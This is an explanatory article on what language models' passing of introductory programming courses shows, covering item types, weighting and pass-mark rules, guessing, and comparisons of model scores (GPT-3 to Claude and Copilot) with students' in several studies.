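# What It Shows When a Language Model Passes an Introductory Programming Course

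## What a first programming course assesses, and what a model's pass might mean

An introductory programming course, which teachers of computing often call CS1, teaches people who have never programmed to read, write and correct short programs, usually in Python or Java. Since 2022, researchers have given the quizzes, exams and projects from such courses to language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and marked the answers as they would a student's. *A systematic review of research on large language models for computer programming* (Zhu, Xu and Ericson, 2025) found 42 empirical studies from 2023 to March 2024 alone, 16 of which were meant to measure how well the tools perform. The main finding is usually that a model passed the course, or would have passed it. What that shows about the model depends on what students have to do to pass.

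### Items, tests and projects

The smallest unit of assessment is an item, which is one question or task that earns its own marks. Many items are multiple choice. In *Thrilled by Your Progress!*, Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) used 530 of these from three Python courses, which give a fair idea of the range. Some ask whether a statement about the language is true, some have a blank to fill in a line of code, and 110 show a snippet and ask what it prints.

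Answering a "what does it print" question takes code tracing, which *A Plan-Tracing Interface for AI-Supported Algorithm Planning* (2026) defines as stepping through a program's execution on a concrete input. A typical tracing item is a few lines long:

```python
numbers = [4, 7, 1]
result = []
for n in numbers:
    result.insert(0, n)
print(result)
```

The answer is `[1, 7, 4]`. The loop takes the numbers in order, but `insert(0, n)` puts each one at the front of the list, so `result` is `[4]` after the first round, `[7, 4]` after the second and `[1, 7, 4]` after the third. A student who thinks `insert` adds to the end will answer `[4, 7, 1]`.

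In a code-writing item the student gets a description and has to produce the program. For example: write a function `average_positive(values)` that returns the average of the positive numbers in a list, or 0 if there are none. One correct answer is:

```python
def average_positive(values):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > 0:
            total = total + v
            count = count + 1
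    if count == 0:
        return 0
    return total / count
```

Students lose marks by leaving out the check on `count`. Without it, the function still correctly returns 4.0 for `[3, -1, 5]`, but it crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero. Denny, Prather and colleagues (2023) report in *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* that Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, had similar trouble with a well-known averaging exercise when the input held no valid values.

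Tracing programs and writing them are separate skills, though practice in one can improve the other. Teachers also tend to mark them differently. According to *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024), a wrong program may earn some points if it resembles one that works, while a tracing answer is often either right or wrong. But at the University of Tartu in Estonia, a program that does not compile (the computer cannot translate it into runnable form) gets zero.

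*Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments* (Lepp and Kaimre, 2026) describes the Tartu course, which also shows how the larger components fit together. First-year students take it in Java after a short Python course. They do weekly quizzes and homework, two group projects, two programming tests and a final exam. In each test they have 105 minutes to write a complete program with several interacting parts, and they may consult the course materials but not AI. In the 60-minute exam they may also search the web, but they can't run any code, so they have to trace it by hand. Students have some freedom over what they build in the projects, which Lepp and Kaimre left out of their comparison because the grading was less consistent.

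### From marks to a pass

Formative assessment helps students learn during the course, whereas summative assessment measures what they have learned. Some courses count formative work towards the grade, although people often assume that only summative work counts. In the course behind *CS1-LLM* (2024), formative work makes up 35% of the grade.

Autograders do much of the marking. This software runs a student's program on test inputs, compares the results with the expected ones, gives marks and often returns a comment. In the project-based course that Savelka and colleagues used, the comment might point out that the program has stored a book's page count as text instead of a whole number. It usually covers one failure at a time and doesn't reveal the exact test. The student can fix the program and resubmit it until the deadline. Other courses use human markers. In the one described in *How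 Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), tutors read the code and expect it to work and to follow the course's conventions.

Each component then has a weight, its fixed share of the final grade. Projects count for 10% in *CS1-LLM* and 45% in the course that *Computational Thinking with Computer Vision* (2025) describes, so a test-taker who is good at exams and bad at projects would get quite different grades in the two. The pass mark, the lowest score that counts as passing, can apply to the whole course or to a part of it. At Tartu, students need 12 of the 16 points on the first programming test, but the second test has no minimum. Some courses also have a gate, as in the Norwegian first course that Kristensen and Høyland describe, where students can't register for the exam until teachers have approved three assignments and a project.

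### How a model "sits" a course

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. A user gives it a prompt, and it produces a reply one small piece at a time. Codex had additional training on code from more than 50 million public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. A model without tools can answer the tracing item above with `[1, 7, 4]`, but it produces that text without running the loop or any other program. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run programs, read the error messages and try again.

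Preparing a course's questions for a model can mean changing or omitting some of them. Lepp and Kaimre pasted the full text of each task, in Estonian, into five chatbots and added no instructions of their own. Savelka and colleagues used a script to send multiple-choice questions one by one. The project instructions were too long for the models of early 2023, so they split the projects into tasks, sometimes split the tasks again, and in places trimmed the wording. In *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested models on questions from 50 courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and excluded every question that depended on a figure or diagram. The final set left out about 57% of the material they had first collected.

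A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it is allowed. Lepp and Kaimre counted only the first reply. On one version of the first Tartu test, Microsoft's Copilot got zero because a mistake with quotation marks kept its program from compiling. With that error corrected, it would have scored 15 out of 16. Students taking the same test could try out their programs before handing them in. Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?*, cite a success rate of 43.5% for Codex's first attempts at 23 exam tasks. When Codex was allowed to resubmit, with the same penalties for wrong submissions as students had faced, it ended with about 78% of the marks on both exams.

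Borges and colleagues put every question to GPT-4 in eight ways, and its score varied by almost thirty points depending on how they counted the answers. Asking directly gave 55.9% correct. Taking the most common of the eight answers gave 65.8%, and counting a question as solved if any of the eight was right gave 85.1%.

A model's result also depends on the tools it can use. In Savelka and colleagues' study, GPT-4 received the autograder's comments and could revise its code until it reached full marks or stopped making changes. But it could not move files or use a command line, so the researchers skipped the activities that needed these, and those activities earned no marks. A coding agent could at least try them. In *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) also allowed revision. Their scripts submitted each model's program to the automatic judge that the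 students used, and the model had a limited number of rounds to repair it.

The Tartu instructor graded the chatbots by the same scheme as the students, and Denny and colleagues ran Codex's programs on the test cases from the original exams. Borges and colleagues had too many open answers for that, so they used GPT-4 to grade them, including its own. They also asked 28 members of the teaching staff to grade a sample. The averages differed by only 2.75%, with GPT-4 the more lenient, although the gap reached 26% in one course. GPT-4's grading may therefore be less reliable for judging a single course than for calculating an average over many.

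### What "pass rate" can mean

The phrase "pass rate" has several meanings in this literature, so figures from different papers often aren't comparable. It can mean the share of items a model gets right, as when the earlier paper by Savelka and colleagues cites a 96% pass rate for Codex on 115 problems from HackerRank, a programming practice site. Yan and colleagues use it for the share of their ten models, or of 120 students, that solved a single exam problem, so it measures how hard the problem is. For Borges and colleagues, the "course pass rate" is the share of courses in which a model reaches some threshold, so the same answers give different rates at different thresholds. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 reached 50% in 89% of the courses, 60% in 68% of them and 70% in only 38%.

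In the earlier Savelka paper, a GPT-3.5 model got 60 of 107 questions right on the tests of a beginners' Python course. It passed one of the five tests, and since the course required all five, it failed the course. This result could be reported as 56%, 20% or 0%, depending on whether one counts questions, tests or courses. It is clearer to call the share of available marks a "score" and to keep "pass rate" for the share of tests or courses in which the score meets the pass mark.

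### Credit and competence

A model's pass can be evidence for two different claims. The credit claim is that a student who handed in the model's work would pass. The competence claim is that the model has the programming ability that a pass is meant to certify.

The best-known studies explicitly set out to test the credit claim. Savelka and colleagues ask whether the generated solutions "would enable a human learner to pass a course". Denny and colleagues ask whether students with no programming knowledge could pass by using these tools. Borges and colleagues frame their study around vulnerability, meaning how exposed a university's assessments are to students who use AI. Lepp and Kaimre come closer to the competence claim, since they offer the systems' marks as evidence of what current systems can do, but they too use the students' questions and marking scheme.

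The same marks are used to support both the credit claim and the competence claim, but they can support the first without giving much support to the second. Suppose that a model's training text included the exam and its solutions. A student who copied out the model's answers would still pass, so the credit claim would stand. The competence claim would lose most of its support, because recall would explain the marks just as well as ability. Savelka and colleagues think it unlikely that their models were trained on the questions, which were not in any public data set, but they accept that if the models had been, the results would be evidence of memorisation.

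Some design choices suit a test of one claim but not the other. Denny and colleagues corrected trivial formatting slips in Codex's output, such as a missing comma, because a student using Codex in an exam would do the same. That is sensible for testing the credit claim, but it gives the model a little human help, which is a problem for testing the competence claim. The 85.1% that Borges and colleagues report assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer among eight, so it describes the performance of a model together with a student who knows part of the subject.

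A score can also understate the model's ability. In one version of the second Tartu test, Anthropic's Claude left out an import statement, the line that makes a piece of library code available, and got zero for a program that would otherwise have earned full marks. A student who submitted that reply unchanged would have got zero, but the score is a poor measure of whether Claude can write Java.

Students can also earn credit without the skills it is supposed to certify. Six of the instructors in *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025) had students who did well on take-home or automatically graded work and then struggled under supervision. The problem predates AI. *Explain Your Code* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that about a third of introductory students whose programs passed the automated tests had difficulty explaining their own code.

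The credit claim also requires that the student can use the model during the assessment. Teachers have been making this harder. *Four Years of GenAI* (2026) reports a survey in which 84% of educators had introduced or increased their use of oral exams or interviews, and 66% had done the same with in-class or supervised assessment. *Self-paced assessment approach combining robustness against and learning with generative AI* (2026) describes a first programming course at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in which a series of supervised module tests replaces the final exam. If the supervision works, a student there gains nothing from a model that would get every item right, but this doesn't mean the model is any worse at programming.

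## How weights and pass marks decide whether a model passes

In 2023 Savelka and colleagues published two studies that tested OpenAI's language models on the same 599 exercises from three Python courses. The models are now far out of date, but the studies are still useful because the researchers reported the number of right answers on every test and the marks for every project. Anyone can use these figures to regrade the same answers under another course's rules, which often changes whether a model passes.

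### Three courses and their rules

Python Essentials 1 (PE1) teaches variables, loops, lists and functions to people who have never programmed. Python Essentials 2 (PE2) continues with modules, exceptions and classes. PE1 is meant to teach students to design, write and debug programs, but both courses assess them only with multiple-choice questions, 149 in PE1 and 148 in PE2. A student or a model can therefore pass either course without writing a program.

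Practical Programming with Python (PPP) has 233 multiple-choice questions, but most of the grade comes from eight projects, which the researchers divided into 69 coding activities. PPP starts with simple functions and ends with web scraping (collecting data from web pages) and data analysis, so it goes well beyond a beginners' course.

PE1 and PE2 each have four module tests and a summary test, and students need at least 70% on each of the five. Quizzes along the way don't count. The 70% requirement is a conjunctive rule, which sets a minimum for every part, whatever the total. Under a compensatory rule, only the total matters, so a high mark in one part can make up for a low mark in another.

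In their earlier study, Savelka and colleagues report that students need 75% overall and at least 70% in each of the eight units to pass PPP. Within a unit, the project counts for 80% and the test for 20%. Students also get 5 marks per project for a post reflecting on what they learned, and these count with the project marks. In the later study, however, they write that there is "no stable grading scheme for PPP", and that the tests rarely count for more than 20%.

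The earlier study tested GPT-3.5 and its immediate predecessor. The later one added GPT-4 and the older GPT-3. Each model answered every multiple-choice question once, with the randomness in its output switched off. Partly correct answers earned no points. On the coding activities, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could resubmit after receiving the autograder's comments. The researchers didn't give these activities to GPT-3 because it couldn't write decent solutions.

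Of the 530 multiple-choice questions, GPT-3 got 199 right, GPT-3.5 got 341 and GPT-4 got 448. On the tests that count in PE1, the three models got 32, 60 and 91 of 107, and in PE2 they got 33, 72 and 95 of 106. GPT-3 failed all ten tests. GPT-3.5 passed one in PE1 and three in PE2, so it failed both courses. It would have passed PE2 with five more right answers, divided as needed among the tests it failed. GPT-4 passed all ten tests. It came closest to failing on the PE1 summary test, where it got 27 of 35 questions right and needed 25.

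### Working out a weighted total

To get a weighted total, multiply the score in each component by its weight and add up the results. With scores s₁, s₂ and so on, and weights that add up to 1:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each PPP project carries 95 marks, and the reflection post brings this to 100. The formula for one unit is therefore:

unit total = 0.8 × (project marks + reflection marks) / 100 + 0.2 × (right answers / test questions)

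In unit 5, on software development, GPT-3.5 earned 9 project marks and answered 7 out of 10 questions correctly. Full marks for the reflection bring its project score to 14 out of 100, so its unit total is 0.8 × 14/100 + 0.2 × 7/10 = 0.112 + 0.140, or 25.2%. The average over all eight units is 67.3%. Savelka and colleagues calculated these totals themselves and concluded that GPT-3.5 failed the course because it scored below 75% overall and reached 70% in only four units.

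They didn't repeat the calculation for GPT-4, so the GPT-4 columns below come from applying the same formula to the counts in the later study, again with 5 reflection marks for every project.

| PPP unit | GPT-3.5, after resubmission | GPT-4, first submission | GPT-4, after resubmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Python basics and functions | 91.8% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 2. Control flow, strings, input and output | 56.1% | 67.0% | 76.6% |
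| 3. Data structures | 80.9% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 4. Object-oriented programming | 89.4% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| 5. Software development | 25.2% | 35.2% | 57.6% |
| 6. Data manipulation | 87.7% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| 7. Web scraping and office documents | 50.4% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| 8. Data analysis | 56.8% | 47.2% | 67.2% |
| **Course total** | **67.3%** | **73.7%** | **82.6%** |

GPT-4's first submissions score just below the 75% it needs overall. Resubmitting raises its total to 82.6%, so it passes if only the course total is considered. Students can also resubmit until the deadline, so the higher figure is the right one to use for the credit claim.

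Savelka and colleagues included the reflection marks because they thought it fair to assume that a GPT model could write acceptable posts. Without those marks, every unit total drops by 4 points, and GPT-4 scores 69.7% before resubmission and 78.6% after it. The pass or fail results based on the total don't change.

The weights also have little effect on whether each model passes. If only the tests counted, GPT-4 would have about 76% after resubmission, and if only the projects counted, it would have about 84%. GPT-3.5 would have between 64% and 68%. Each model did about as well on the tests as on the projects, so shifting weight between them changes its total only slightly.

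Weights matter much more when a model is good at one component and poor at another. In PE1, GPT-3.5 got 36 of 42 quiz questions right (85.7%) but only 56.1% on the tests. The quizzes have no weight in PE1. If they made up half the grade and students needed 70% of the total, GPT-3.5 would pass with 70.9%. If they made up 35%, the share of formative work in the *CS1-LLM* course, it would fail with 66.4%.

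*The Lazy Student's Dream* (Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik, 2025) reports that ChatGPT earned a B in a control systems course for aerospace engineering students, which is not a first programming course. ChatGPT's overall grade was 82.24%, close to the class average of 84.99%. It scored about 90% on both homework and exams but only 64.34% on projects, where students averaged 80.99%. These figures imply that projects counted for roughly 30% of the grade. If they had counted for 80%, as in PPP, ChatGPT would have ended with about 69%.

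### Did GPT-4 pass the third course?

In the abstract of the later study, Savelka and colleagues describe GPT-4 as "confidently passing the courses with no human involvement". That is a fair description of its results in PE1 and PE2. In PPP, GPT-4 has a comfortable total but fails under the earlier study's rule, because it scored 57.6% in unit 5 and 67.2% in unit 8 and needed 70% in both.

The researchers acknowledge this, saying that GPT-4's project score after resubmission would "almost certainly" let a student pass, but only if students don't have to reach a minimum on every project. The earlier study had reported a minimum for every unit. Given the researchers' remark, that minimum may not have applied in every offering of the course, so whether GPT-4 passed all three courses depends on the version of PPP.

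Under the 70% minimum, no single pair of weights for tests and projects would let GPT-4 pass both unit 5 and unit 8. In unit 5 it had a perfect test and a poor project, so it would pass only if projects counted for less than about 57% of the grade. In unit 8 it scored 2 out of 5 on the test and did better on the project, so projects would have to count for more than about 88%.

But both failures are less clear-cut than they look from the totals. In unit 8, one more right answer on the five-question test would have added 4 points and lifted GPT-4 to 71.2%. In unit 5, GPT-4 needed only 16 more marks to pass, and the researchers skipped activities worth 24 marks, which involved moving files or using a command line. A student using GPT-4 could have moved the files and typed the commands, so the failure in unit 5 is weak evidence against the credit claim. For the competence claim, it is evidence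 of what GPT-4 could do without tools in 2023.

A teacher who wants every student to have learned some debugging and testing needs to set a minimum mark for that unit, since a student can otherwise make up for a low mark there with high marks in data structures. But a unit score is less reliable than a course score because it is based on less of the student's work. When students have to clear eight minimums, some will fail because of one unlucky answer on a short test.

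### Rules in other courses

*Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) uses a purely compensatory rule. Each solution gets a level, such as "Mastery" or "Developing", that is worth a set number of grade points, and the average over all problems determines the model's letter grade. Mastery is worth 8.45 points and a solution that can't be graded is worth 0, so a model that mastered four fifths of the problems and produced nothing gradable for the rest would average 6.76 points, which is a B.

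Students must pass the final exam to pass a first Python course at George Washington University in the United States, according to the university's *CS 1012* page. The exam carries 1,000 points and each assignment 500. The page explains that students will succeed in the exam only if they have actually done the assigned work. A student who got full marks on every assignment with a model's help could still fail the course by failing the exam.

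The University of Helsinki's Python Programming MOOC is an introductory course open to anyone online. According to its *Grading and exams* page, the exercises and the exam each count for half of the grade. To pass, students need 50% overall, 50% in the exam, and at least 25% of the exercise points in each of the course's seven parts. If they are below 25% in any part, their exam is not graded.

Under the Helsinki rules, with PPP's projects counted as the exercises and its tests as the exam, GPT-3.5 would have about 66% overall. That is enough for a grade of 2 out of 5, but its 9 of 95 marks on the fifth project would keep its exam from being graded. GPT-4's first submissions would fail in the same way, with 14 of 95 marks on that project. After resubmission, GPT-4 would have 42 of 95 on the project and 81% overall, and would pass with a grade of 4, the second highest, although the same answers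 fail PPP under its own 70% minimums.

### Changing the pass mark

Under each rule, a model has a highest pass mark at which it still passes. When every part has to reach the pass mark, this is the model's lowest score on any part. The following table gives this highest pass mark for the two 2023 studies, with PPP scores after resubmission.

| What has to reach the pass mark | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
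|---|---|---|---|
| Every test in PE1 | 20.0% | 48.6% | 77.1% |
| Every test in PE2 | 23.5% | 56.3% | 86.7% |
| The course total in PPP | not tested | 67.3% | 82.6% |
| Every unit in PPP | not tested | 25.2% | 57.6% |

If the pass mark were 40%, GPT-3.5 would pass PE1, because its lowest score on a test that counts is 48.6%. At 50% it would fail PE1 because of the summary test, where it got 17 of 35 questions right, one too few. It would pass PE2, the more advanced course, at either mark.

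With a pass mark of 40% on the course total, GPT-3.5 would pass PPP by more than 27 points. If every unit also had to reach 40%, it would fail because it scored 25.2% in unit 5. GPT-4 would pass under either rule after resubmission. With its first submissions, it would fail the unit minimum because it scored 35.2% in unit 5.

Scores rose so much between 2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3, and 2023 that GPT-3 fails PE1 and PE2 at every pass mark in common use, while GPT-4 passes both. The choice of pass mark changes the result only for GPT-3.5. Savelka and colleagues acknowledge that some countries have much lower pass marks, and that their contrast between GPT-4 and the earlier models might not hold there.

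### Pass marks in official regulations

Some governments set a national pass mark. Estonia has had one since the 1999/2000 academic year, and its education and youth agency gives it as 51% in examinations (Harno, 2025). GPT-3.5 would fail PE1 there because of two tests, including a module test on which it got exactly 50%. Individual components can have higher thresholds, such as the minimum on Tartu's first programming test, which works out at 75%.

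British undergraduates often need only 40% to pass. The University of Westminster's *Handbook of Academic Regulations 2026* (2026) sets the pass mark at 40 for undergraduate modules and 50 for master's modules. The module mark is a weighted average, and students can normally pass the module even if they fail one of its components. But the university can designate a component as "qualifying". Students who miss the minimum mark for that component fail the module, and the university records their module mark as 39 at most.

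First-year students at Westminster may get the credit anyway. The examination board gives them a "condoned pass" for up to 40 of the year's 120 credits if their module mark is at least 30, unless their course has an exception. Suppose PPP were a first-year module at Westminster and unit 5 a qualifying component with a minimum of 40. A student with GPT-3.5's marks would average 67. The university would reduce that to 39 because of unit 5, but the board could still grant the credit.

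The United States has no national grading system. According to TIMSS & PIRLS's *Monitoring Student Progress in Mathematics and Science*, institutions or individual teachers generally decide how to grade. In Kean University's *Grading System*, for example, anything below 60% is an F and earns no credit, 60% to 69.9% is a D, and a C starts at 70%. On that scale, GPT-3.5's total in PPP would be a D, and GPT-4's would be a C on first submissions and a B− after resubmission.

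At Cumberland University in Tennessee, a D is a passing grade, but the university's *Grading Scale Undergraduate* warns that students with a D may not be able to take a higher course that has a C as its prerequisite. GPT-3.5's 67.3% could therefore earn credit for a first course but be too low for entry to the second.

### Why 40% can be as strict as 70%

How hard it is to earn a given percentage depends on the questions and on how teachers mark the answers, so these numbers don't show that British standards are lower than American ones.

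PE1 shows how question difficulty affects whether a model passes. Each of its four modules has a quiz and a test on the same topics, and Savelka and colleagues found the test questions considerably more challenging. GPT-3.5 scored at least 70% on all four quizzes but on only one of the four module tests. A teacher could make PE1 much easier to pass without changing the 70% rule by putting quiz questions into the tests.

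The same student work could also get very different percentages in two courses that mark differently. PE1 and PE2 give no marks for partly correct answers, whereas Borges and colleagues gave GPT-4 a share of the mark for each correct choice when a question had several. The Copilot program that got zero at Tartu because of its quotation marks might have received most of the marks elsewhere.

Testing specialists distinguish between a passing score and a standard. Kane, cited in *Standard setting*, treats the passing score as a point on the scale of marks and the standard as the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable performance. If an exam gets harder and the standard stays the same, the passing score has to go down.

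Tekian and Norcini (2015), in *Overcome the 60% passing score and improve the quality of assessment*, criticise medical schools that use the same pass mark, such as 60%, for every exam. If one version of an exam is slightly harder than another, a fixed mark gives an unfair advantage to the students who take the easier version, and some may pass without being qualified. *Comparison of the validity of bookmark and Angoff standard setting methods* notes the same problem in places where the usual mark is 10 or 12 out of 20.

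One alternative is a relative standard, which sets the pass mark according to how all the students did, for example at two standard deviations below the mean. Tekian and Norcini reject this too, because one year's students may be better than the next year's. They prefer an absolute standard, which a panel of experts sets by deciding how much students need to know.

The Angoff method is a widely used way to set a pass mark. Experts picture a borderline student, who is as likely to fail the exam as to pass it, and estimate the probability that this student will answer each question correctly. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* explains that experts who find this difficult can imagine 100 borderline students and estimate how many would answer correctly. The average of the experts' estimates for a question is its pass mark, and the sum of these is the pass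 mark for the exam.

Suppose an exam has three questions, and the experts expect 90, 60 and 30 of 100 borderline students to answer them correctly. The pass mark is then 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8 out of 3, or 60%. If the experts replace the questions with harder ones and their estimates fall to 70, 40 and 10, the pass mark falls to 1.2 out of 3, or 40%, so the same borderline student would just pass either exam.

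A university can keep its official pass mark even when a standard-setting method produces a different one. Tekian and Norcini give the example of an exam whose pass mark is 54% by the Angoff method, at a university that requires 60%. The university can rescale all the marks so that 54% becomes 60%. An official 60% may therefore correspond to a different share of correct answers.

Formal standard setting still depends on judgement. The pass mark varies with the method and the choice of experts. Tekian and Norcini say there is no "gold standard", as does *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*. But a formal method does give teachers a reason for the number they choose. Savelka and colleagues take the 70% pass mark in PE1 and PE2 as given. One can't tell whether that mark is demanding or lenient without knowing how well a borderline student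 would do on those questions.

Applying a 40% pass mark to GPT-3.5's PE1 answers shows how much the result depends on the pass mark when the questions stay the same. It doesn't show what would happen at a British university, because a teacher there with a pass mark of 40% might have set harder questions, and GPT-3.5 might have got fewer of them right.

### How much guessing contributes

On a multiple-choice test, even a test-taker who knows nothing will get some answers right. If somebody knows a share p of the answers and picks at random among k options on the rest, the expected score is:

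score = p + (1 − p) / k

The sample questions from the three Python courses have between two and five options. With four options, a person who knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest can expect to score 40%, and one who knows 60% can expect to score 70%. So a pass mark of 70% requires three times as much knowledge as a pass mark of 40%, although it is less than twice as high.

By the same formula, GPT-3.5's 48.6% on the PE1 summary test corresponds to knowing about 31% of the answers, if every question had four options. GPT-3 scored 20% on that test, below the 25% that random guessing would average. GPT-3 got 25 of PPP's 48 true/false questions right, and tossing a coin would average 24.

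Even GPT-4 scored close to chance on true/false questions that included code. It got 13 of 23 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about a third of the time. On those without code, it got 23 of 25 right, which would be very unlikely by guessing.

The formula is only a rough guide for students, who can often rule out one or two options before guessing. It fits language models less well because the researchers in these studies set them to give their most likely answer rather than choose at random. A model may systematically favor a wrong option, which would put its score below chance.

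Luck matters most on a short test with a low pass mark. On a test with ten four-option questions, a random guesser has about a 22% chance of reaching 40%, but only about a 0.4% chance of reaching 70%. Longer tests and rules that require passing every test reduce the role of luck. A guesser would have about a six in a million chance of passing PE1 at 40%, which requires reaching that mark on each of five tests with a total of 107 questions. Guessing may have inflated GPT-3.5's scores in PE1, but it can't explain why the model would pass at 40%.

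Some teachers deduct marks for wrong answers to cancel the benefit of guessing. With four options, deducting a third of a mark for each wrong answer makes the expected gain from a random guess zero. A test-taker who answers every question and gets 60% right then scores 46.7%, which is a pass at Westminster but a fail in Estonia.

### Fifty courses at three pass marks

All of these choices affect the course pass rates from EPFL, the best-known figures for a whole university. Borges and colleagues based these rates on the answer each model gave most often to each of 5,579 questions, 3,460 of them multiple choice.

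On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 passed 68% of the courses at a pass mark of 60% but 38% at 70%. It therefore scored between 60% and 70% in about three courses out of ten, so a small change in the pass mark in that range has a large effect on the pass rate. Both models also passed more courses on multiple-choice questions than on open questions. At a pass mark of 50%, GPT-4 passed 89% of the courses on multiple-choice questions and 77% on open questions, while GPT-3.5 passed 70% and 50%.

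The pass mark also affects which degree programme looks more exposed to AI. At a pass mark of 50%, GPT-4 passed all the physics bachelor's courses that Borges and colleagues sampled and 91.7% of the computer science bachelor's courses. With the same answers and a pass mark of 60%, it passed 55.6% in physics and 66.7% in computer science.

Borges and colleagues scored all 50 courses the same way instead of following each course's own rules. Some EPFL courses penalise wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, but the study gave wrong answers zero points, so GPT-4's scores in those courses are probably too high. The researchers also left out projects and laboratory work and didn't apply each course's weights. In their example, exams count for 90% of a course's grade and assignments for 10%, but their data might contain a balanced mixture of the two.

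The published figures are therefore pass rates on a pool of questions from each course, and the pass rates under the courses' actual rules could be higher or lower. If GPT-4 did better on assignments than on exams, an equal mixture would overstate its grade in that course. Borges and colleagues point out that a university couldn't simply raise its pass marks to 70% to keep models from passing, because more students would fail too.

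## What it means to score above the average student

A criterion-referenced interpretation compares a score with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark. A norm-referenced interpretation compares it with the scores of other test-takers, for example by giving its rank in the class. On a 40-mark exam with a pass mark of 20, a score of 24 is a pass in any class, but it is above average in a class that averages 18 and below average in one that averages 30.

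In *Performance of Large Language Models in a Computer Science Degree Program*, Krüger and Gref (2023) graded Microsoft's BingAI and other models against fixed standards on ten modules at a German university of applied sciences. They converted the scores to the German scale, where 1.0 is the best grade and 4.0 the lowest pass. BingAI scored 68.8% in Interactive Systems, which has a pass mark of about a third, and received a 2.4. In Numerical Analysis, which has a pass mark of 50%, it scored 68% and received a 2.9. The conversion uses the score, the pass mark and the maximum, but no student's marks, so BingAI would have received the same grades whether it was the best or the worst in the class.

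A class's marks give a rough idea of how hard an exam was, which a percentage alone doesn't. Lepp and Kaimre similarly use student results in their study of the Tartu course as a reference point for interpreting the chatbots' marks. They say they aren't trying to establish whether people or AI systems are superior.

### Rankings from 2022 and 2023

Finnie-Ansley and colleagues (2022) made the first of these comparisons, giving Codex 23 questions from two exams in a first programming course. *The Robots are Here* (Prather, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes Codex's results as similar to those of students in the top quarter of the class. Those results include Codex's new attempts at questions it had first answered wrong.

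Prather and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, allowing up to ten attempts at each question. GPT-4 solved 22 of the 23. It got 16 right on the first attempt, and four more needed only a trivial correction, such as adding a missing full stop to the output, which the researchers made by hand and counted as an extra attempt. It never solved the last question of the second exam, which asked for bar graphs made of text. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 would have been one of the top students in the class.

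Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, mixed GPT-3.5's answers with about 200 student papers from a second-year exam on algorithms and data structures at the University of Tübingen. They copied out the model's answers by hand because the students' papers were handwritten. Ten teaching assistants marked one exercise each without knowing about the experiment. GPT-3.5 scored 20.5 out of 40, just above the pass mark of 20 but below the student average of 23.9. It would have scored exactly 20 if one marker had not overlooked a mistake.

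GPT-4 later scored 24 on the same exam, although this time the marking wasn't blind. Bordt and von Luxburg describe GPT-4's performance as on a par with the average student's. Krüger and Gref cite the same result as GPT-4 outperforming the average student, which is literally true, but the difference was only a tenth of a mark.

In *Can ChatGPT Pass An Introductory Level Functional Language Programming Course?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treated ChatGPT as one of 314 students throughout a second-year course in OCaml. Programmers write OCaml programs mainly by combining functions. Homework counted for 30% of the grade, the midterm for 20% and the final exam for 50%. Their abstract reports that ChatGPT earned a B− and ranked 155th, almost exactly in the middle of the class.

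ChatGPT ranked 155th only with the researchers' help. They reworded questions, gave hints, supplied test cases and showed it a worked example. On one multiple-choice question, they told it that its answer was wrong and explained how OCaml numbers the items in a list. Without help it ranked 220th, so about 70% of the class did better. The B−, however, seems to be its grade without help. Weighting the published scores as the course does gives about 80% with help and about 66% without, which is close to the 67% that Geng and colleagues report.

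A student who used ChatGPT to reach 155th would need to know when an answer was wrong and what hint to give. 220th is the relevant rank for judging what ChatGPT could do alone.

Counting the assignments on which a model beats the class average can be misleading. Without help, ChatGPT scored above the average on seven of the ten homework assignments, yet it ranked only 271st for homework overall. It got no marks on two assignments and about a third of the marks on another.

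These rankings are out of date. Codex was already unavailable when Prather and colleagues wrote their report, and the other models are several generations old.

### Five chatbots in the Tartu course

Lepp and Kaimre (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Microsoft's Copilot because students on the course reported using them most. All were free versions except Copilot, which the university provides to its students. The results therefore apply to widely used chatbots in early 2026, not to the strongest models at the end of that year.

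Each chatbot had one attempt at each of three versions of the two Java programming tests, with the questions in Estonian. For the final exam, it answered ten questions on every topic, and Lepp and Kaimre added up its average marks to get a typical exam score. They had tested ChatGPT-3.5 and Copilot on the same tests and exam questions a year earlier. Both studies use the same student results, so a change in a chatbot's position can't be due to a weaker or stronger class.

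| | Test 1 (out of 16) | Test 2 (out of 16) | Exam (out of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 | 14.65 | 12.13 | 23.82 |
| ChatGPT, 2026 | 15.75 | 15.00 | 31.01 |
| Copilot, 2025 | 15.85 | 14.87 | 27.13 |
| Copilot, 2026 | 10.67 | 16.00 | 29.49 |
| DeepSeek, 2026 | 15.75 | 15.67 | 29.50 |
| Gemini, 2026 | 16.00 | 16.00 | 30.73 |
| Claude, 2026 | 16.00 | 10.67 | 30.95 |
| Student mean | 14.61 | 13.39 | 26.90 |
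| Student median | 15.70 | 14.75 | 27.33 |

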